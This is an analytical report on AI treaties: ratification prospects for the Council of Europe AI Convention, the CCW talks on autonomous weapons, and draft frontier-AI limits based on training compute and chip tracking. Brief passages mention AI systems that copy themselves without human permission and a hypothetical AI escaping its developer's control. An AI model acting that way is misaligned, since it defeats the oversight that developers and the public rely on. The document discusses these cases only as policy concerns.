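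Under EU law, agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states, so a single EU ratification extends the convention's rules to 27 countries. It counts as only one ratification towards the total needed for the convention to enter into force, and it is not one of the three required from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council.

Nineteen of the Council's 46 members are outside the EU. Fifteen of them have signed the convention, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Of the 15, only Bosnia and Herzegovina has ratified it. The convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from the other 18 non-EU members. The third could also come from one of the eleven states outside the Council that took part in the drafting.

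Other states cannot join until the convention is in force, and even then the Committee of Ministers can invite a state only if every existing party agrees.

The negotiators chose a threshold that looked easy to meet with 46 member states but is considerably harder with only the 19 outside the EU. Requiring two member states, or counting the EU as several, would have fitted better, but the EU made its final decision long after the negotiators had finished the text.

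### The dispute over 27 votes

The EU may still let its member states join, because the number of votes it gets may be disputed. The convention does not say how many votes each party will have in the Conference of the Parties. The Conference must agree on its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force, and the EU will try to obtain 27 votes, one for each member state.

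Other parties have reasons to resist giving the EU 27 votes. With five parties, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes. If every current signatory joined, it would still have 27 of 47, or 57 per cent, unless the others also received extra votes. The EU can argue that a single vote would give it the same weight as San Marino, even though it represents most of the Council of Europe's members.

Since the rules require consensus, any party could block the EU's request, and the EU could block any rules that did not include it. Under the Council's decision, if the EU cannot obtain 27 votes "despite its best efforts", the European Commission should propose empowering EU countries to join alongside it. Each country could then cast its own vote. The convention could therefore gain up to 27 more parties if the EU fails to obtain the votes, although each country would have to complete its own approval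 process.

This fallback cannot help the convention reach its ratification threshold, because the Conference consists of parties and cannot meet or refuse the request for votes until the convention is in force. The EU's governments could decide earlier to let their countries join, but their existing decision provides for joining only if the request fails.

EU countries also seem reluctant to give up their place in such treaties permanently. The decision calls for a new assessment of who may join any future agreement, including one on AI, and describes a "direct and active role" for EU countries as of the utmost importance. It instructs the Commission not to discuss national security in the Conference. A later AI treaty could therefore be open to individual EU countries from the start.

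### The Oviedo Convention at the same age

On 4 July 1999, 27 months after it opened for signature, the Oviedo Convention had four ratifications, twice as many as the AI Convention has now. Denmark ratified next, in August. Four of those first five states (Slovakia, Greece, Slovenia and Denmark) are EU members today. Under the rule the EU applies to the AI Convention, San Marino is the only one of the five that could have ratified.

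Without the countries now in the EU, the first four parties to the Oviedo Convention would have been San Marino, Georgia, Moldova and Türkiye, in that order. Even with the EU as a fifth party, the convention would not have entered into force until 2004, seven years after it opened for signature. The comparison is rough, since governments might have acted sooner if they had known that the treaty depended on them. But it suggests that the AI Convention's slow start has much to do with how few countries are able to ratify it, and is only weak evidence that governments dislike the text.

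The AI Convention also has advantages that the Oviedo Convention lacked. It does not require governments to decide whether embryos deserve protection, and AI receives far more political attention than medical research did in the 1990s. If states avoid treaties because of the burdens they impose, countries should find this one easy to join. But as with the Oviedo Convention, joining may give them little they could not get from ordinary laws.

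### Who might ratify next

Bosnia and Herzegovina shows that a small country can ratify quickly. Its government approved joining in June 2025 and told the responsible ministry to prepare the ratification papers as soon as the country had signed, according to the government's *Councill of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session* (2025). The country signed that December and ratified less than eleven months later. It ratified two other Council of Europe treaties on the same day, much as governments often ratified several Oviedo protocols together.

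Seven of the 15 member signatories are candidates for EU membership: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. If they join the EU, they will have to apply the AI Act, so they would need to make most of the changes the convention requires anyway. Ratifying early also lets a government show it accepts European standards, which probably motivated many of the first Oviedo parties. These countries and the smallest states, such as Andorra and San Marino, are the most likely to ratify next.

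The larger European signatories will probably take longer. The Swiss government is due to open a consultation on its legislation in spring 2027. Only then does a bill go to parliament, and voters may afterwards be able to demand a referendum, so Switzerland is unlikely to ratify before 2029. British ministers have given no date. Norway has committed to the stronger option on companies, which suggests that it intends to ratify, but it would first need matching national rules. Like Iceland and Liechtenstein, it adopts much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area, and it may prefer to finish that work before ratifying. Ukraine has accepted a lighter obligation on companies, but its parliament is also dealing with the war.

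Among the non-members, the United States was the most enthusiastic at the start. Rotenberg expected it to strongly influence whether other observer states joined, as it had with the Budapest Convention. The present US government rejects international control of AI, and ratifying the convention as a treaty would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so American ratification is very unlikely for now. Three other non-members did not simply follow the United States. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, after the change of government in Washington, and Uruguay signed that September, but none of the three has ratified.

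A convention with the EU, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Andorra, San Marino and Moldova as its parties would be legally valid. The EU's membership would mean it covered a very large market, but almost none of the companies that build the most capable models would be headquartered within its territory. The threshold does not depend on where these companies are based, because ratification by San Marino counts as much as ratification by the United Kingdom.

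### When the convention might enter into force

The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the fifth state ratified on 10 March 2027, for example, the three months would end on 10 June and the convention would enter into force on 1 July. Even if three states ratified before the end of December 2026, it could not enter into force before April 2027.

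The record so far suggests a long wait, although the first years are normally slow because governments have to prepare bills. The 15 member states that signed have together spent about 26 years as signatories without ratifying, and only one of them, Bosnia and Herzegovina, has ratified. That is a rate of roughly 4 per cent a year for each signatory. After the Oviedo Convention reached the same age, 15 of the 42 members that had not yet ratified did so in the next five and a half years, or about 8 per cent a year. The rate among signatories was probably higher, because the 42 included countries that had not signed.

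A simple calculation turns such rates into dates. Let *p* be the chance that a waiting signatory ratifies in any one year, and let *h* = −ln(1 − *p*) be the corresponding continuous rate. With 14 signatories waiting, the average time until three of them ratify is

1/(14*h*) + 1/(13*h*) + 1/(12*h*)

If *p* is 10 per cent, *h* is 0.105 and the three waits are about 0.68, 0.73 and 0.79 years, or 2.2 years in total. The table starts from 5 December 2026 and adds the three-month period and the wait until the next month begins. In the last column, one non-member such as Japan or Canada ratifies in time, so only two more members are needed.

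| Yearly chance for each signatory | Three more members | Two members and a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | October 2031 | February 2030 |
| 10 per cent | June 2029 | September 2028 |
| 20 per cent | April 2028 | December 2027 |

A reasonable estimate is that the convention will enter into force between December 2027 and June 2029, most likely during 2028. This assumes a yearly chance of ratification of 10 to 20 per cent, well above the rate so far. The main reasons to expect a faster pace are that both ratifications came in the past seven months and several signatories have had more than two years to prepare. If the pace stays at 4 or 5 per cent, the convention may not enter into force until after 2030. The estimate also assumes that EU countries stay out and that the four members which have not signed contribute no ratifications.

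The calculation treats each government's decision as independent, which is unrealistic because governments often save ratifications for a ceremony. The EU deposited its ratification at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Council of Europe's list for that day includes more than a dozen other signatures and ratifications of various treaties. If three signatories used a similar meeting in May 2027, the convention would enter into force that September.

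## Whether binding limits on military and frontier AI could win ratification

The AI Convention contains no duty aimed at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The same articles cover a small program that sorts welfare claims and the largest model. Because national defence and most research fall outside the convention, a government could ratify it and keep building autonomous weapons and ever larger models. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but that is EU law and does not bind the convention's other parties.

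A treaty limiting military or frontier AI would require far more of the states that lead in the technology. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years, but for frontier AI there are only proposals from researchers and campaigners.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

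Since 2024, a group of government experts chaired by the Netherlands has worked on draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. Under the December 2025 version (CCW GGE 2025), states may use these weapons only in line with the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. States must not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, though they may keep a few for training and developing countermeasures. The text also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

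Most of this restates existing law, which already forbids attacks on civilians. A state that considers its own weapons lawful would have little to give up. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a firmer text that also bans systems designed to target people (ICRC, 2026).

Such a modest draft would require little change in states' conduct, but it still met resistance, partly because a draft can become stricter during negotiation and several governments want to rule that out in advance. A UN transcript of the experts' talks records Türkiye's view that references to human control create no new legal standard and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

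The experts adopted a text on 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a definition of these weapons that 128 countries had agreed on, and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Campaigners thought the text had been badly weakened.

### How many states want a treaty

Counts of the supporters range from 76 to 164 because they measure different things. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to ask the experts to complete their elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that the full Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons the following month by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Another resolution won 163 votes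 in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolutions are not binding, so a government gives up very little by voting yes.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from a group that monitors governments' positions for campaigners, counts 130 states that have at some time supported a binding instrument. Only 76 had agreed by September to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Seventy of those were parties to the CCW and made up a narrow majority of its members.

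Support for a binding instrument is also weaker among the governments that participate most. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the experts' March session, 13 supported one, 8 did not and 5 had taken no position. Russia spoke the most, and the United States was among the top five.

### What the review conference decided

The parties had to decide their next step at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were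 open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. It began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, with majority support. By Thursday evening, all its main terms had alternatives in brackets. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30.

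The final decision of 21 November gives the experts two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the softer wording to Russia, while Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames the United States as well. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross (ICRC 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

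Even if the experts succeed, a binding limit is years away. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force after its adoption in 1995. At the same pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in the second half of 2031, and Russia or the United States could still decline to join it.

Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the landmine ban after the CCW had agreed only on weaker rules. A majority could then write a stricter treaty that Russia could not block. But the states most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale would probably stay out. Neighbours of Russia might hesitate too, since five of them have just left the landmine ban. A treaty without the main military powers could still make these weapons less respectable and discourage companies from supplying them, but it would do little for a country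 whose enemy had never joined.

Governments find it hard to agree even on narrower military rules. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee passed a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Russia and the United States opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association. Yet a year earlier the American and Chinese presidents had jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that a government may accept a principle in a joint statement with a rival but reject it in a UN text.

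### Calls for red lines

Campaigners on frontier AI mostly ask governments to ban a few dangerous things and leave the rest to ordinary regulation. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. Its organisers' examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human permission. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any binding red lines.

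A statement later that autumn went further, calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely.

Calls to limit self-copying AI and superintelligence raise different drafting problems. A government can test in a laboratory whether a model copies itself, but nobody can test for superintelligence before someone has built it. A ban on superintelligence therefore needs a substitute criterion that inspectors can measure in advance.

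The United Nations has not taken up either proposal as a treaty. In 2025, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussing non-military AI that was due to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. It had no mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the planned result was a summary by its co-chairs. Governments can use the forum to find where they agree, but taking part does not commit them to limit their own models.

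### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers believe superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The treaty measures a model's danger by the amount of computation used to train it.

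| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed freely |

This limit is very strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computation the draft permits. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train another on that scale. Because better methods get more out of the same computation, the agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

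Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead the agreement through a small executive council. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but others did not, the next competitor might need a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join. Members would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, while states that refused could face sanctions. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt their AI projects, which could start a conflict.

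Verification depends on tracking chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones and only a few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and factories would report new ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to those sites, but mechanisms built into the chips might later monitor their use.

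A rough calculation shows how well the chip limit matches the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them, at 8 × 10¹⁵ a second, would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only two weeks to reach 10²². A small hidden group of chips could therefore complete a training run that needed approval, but would be unlikely to complete a prohibited one. Secret research would be a more serious gap, because a few people with a good idea may not need much electricity.

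Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out now, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They also list the plan's drawbacks: useful AI would go undeveloped, the United States would lose its lead, industry would suffer losses, inspections could leak secrets, and there would be some new openings for authoritarian control.

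### How such an agreement could end

States may refuse a temporary limit if they suspect it will become permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and climate change. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a single state that wants to leave early.

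Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computation used in training, and uses four standards to judge possible conditions for relaxing the cap. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the cap loosens only when the danger has fallen. The others are whether the condition respects each state's freedom to decide, how easily everyone can verify that it has been met, and whether earlier treaties used something similar.

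No single condition for lifting the limits does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is clear, but AI companies could spend the last year preparing to race, and would know when to lobby against renewal. A council of scientists could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with its verdict, and some would not join if outsiders could decide when they may resume development. Asking the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a system meets a safety requirement, would leave it less discretion but might miss other dangers.

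Finke therefore recommends a cap that holds for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

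Four months is a short notice period for withdrawal. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so if the United States prepared secretly and then withdrew, China could lose much of its chance to catch up before the notice ran out. A longer period would make the promise more reliable but might keep out a government that fears being trapped. The period should probably depend on how well inspectors can detect secret preparations, and it would need revising as construction gets faster.

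### Four technologies compared

| | Biomedicine | AI Convention | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that must join | Few: each protects its own patients | Five to take effect, but more to cover the leading companies | The main military powers and their rivals | The United States and China first, then almost everyone |
| Cost of staying out | Almost none | Small | Criticism, but the state keeps its weapons | Sanctions or worse under the draft |
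| Whether cheating shows | Laws are public, but clinics are harder to check | Partly, through reports and national regulators | Rarely, since a software update can add autonomy | Large training sites show, research mostly does not |
| Speed of change | Slow, with sudden advances such as CRISPR | Fast, but the text is general | Fast, especially in wartime | Very fast |
| Existing law | A great deal in most parties | Much in the EU, less elsewhere | The laws of war, but no dedicated treaty | Little beyond the EU's AI Act, and no comparable ban |

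The Oviedo Convention could take effect with only five states because patients in Slovakia, for example, benefited even if Germany stayed out. A cap on frontier AI that bound only five small states would protect nobody. It would also have little national law to build on. Many countries already ban heritable genome editing, but no leading AI country forbids its companies to train larger models.

### Which lessons from biomedicine transfer

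The United Nations negotiations on cloning failed to produce a treaty because of an attempt to widen a popular ban. Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons could lose a modest protocol in the same way if they insist on banning every system that targets people. Campaigners would run the same risk if they tied a firm limit on AI in nuclear command to a general halt in AI development.

The Dutch deadlock of 2004 is a reason to share Finke's interest in how a limit ends. The governing parties wanted their ban on creating embryos to stay temporary, so a treaty ban that lapsed after ten years unless they renewed it might have suited them. Governments that are unsure about AI could want an end date for the same reason.

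The Oviedo Convention's ban on heritable genome editing also shows how hard it is to amend a treaty after the science has advanced. A limit on computation would become outdated much sooner. Scher and colleagues would let a small council change the thresholds. This is more practical, but many national parliaments might object to a treaty whose main limit could change after they had approved it.

Reservations do not transfer well to treaties on military and frontier AI, because an American exception for one class of autonomous weapon would give China a reason to claim the same. A low threshold for entry into force does not transfer well either, because it suits treaties whose members lose little by going first. The Oviedo Convention relies mainly on national courts for enforcement, but such courts seldom review secret weapons programmes or know what happens inside an AI laboratory.

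### Whether a few leading states could agree

One reason a deal on frontier AI might succeed is that few governments must agree at first. Two countries contain most frontier development, whereas the talks on autonomous weapons need 128 to consent. The two can negotiate privately and adapt the terms to their own concerns. Large training runs are also easier to detect than embryo research because they need scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and big buildings. Shared fear helped the superpowers limit nuclear arms, and leading AI developers have warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Public opinion may also help, as Finke cites surveys that suggest support for limits in the United States and Britain. A narrow first step, such as notifying each other of the largest training runs, would reveal much less than permanent inspectors and test whether the two sides could work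 together.

Sceptics can point out that the United States, as the leader in AI, has the most to lose from limits and would have to trust that China had no secret programme. Counting chips cannot rule one out, because better algorithms make a given number of chips more powerful every year. Slow negotiation is another obstacle. Governments needed more than a decade to reach a non-binding mandate on autonomous weapons, while an AI lead can disappear within a year. A threshold might be out of date by the time negotiators agreed on it, and so allow systems they had meant to prevent.

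Ratification is also harder because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president could avoid that vote with an executive agreement, but the next president could abandon the agreement just as easily. China would then have little reason to accept permanent inspections in return.

The sceptics have the better case for now. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown it would accept a cap on its own country's models. A binding limit like the one in the 2025 draft is very unlikely before a new US president takes office in January 2029. A short agreement between the two countries on a specific danger is more likely, particularly if it requires no inspections. On autonomous weapons, the most probable result is a non-binding text in 2028, perhaps followed by a separate treaty among states that have few such weapons.

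Some events could quickly change the prospects for ratification. An accident in which an AI system caused many deaths or escaped its developer's control would make the shared danger much easier to believe, and agreement would be more likely if both governments had access to the evidence. A successful trial of chips that produce proof of what they are computing would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, as would a joint American and Chinese exercise at a single data centre. The American election of November 2028 could also affect the prospects, and so could China's response if anyone offers it a draft with real obligations.

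Other events would make a deal harder. A war over Taiwan, where factories produce most of the world's advanced chips, would end co-operation and could scatter production among many countries. A new training method that needed little computation would weaken any limit based on computation. If autonomous weapons decided a major battle, even governments that now vote for a treaty might want to buy the weapons before joining one.
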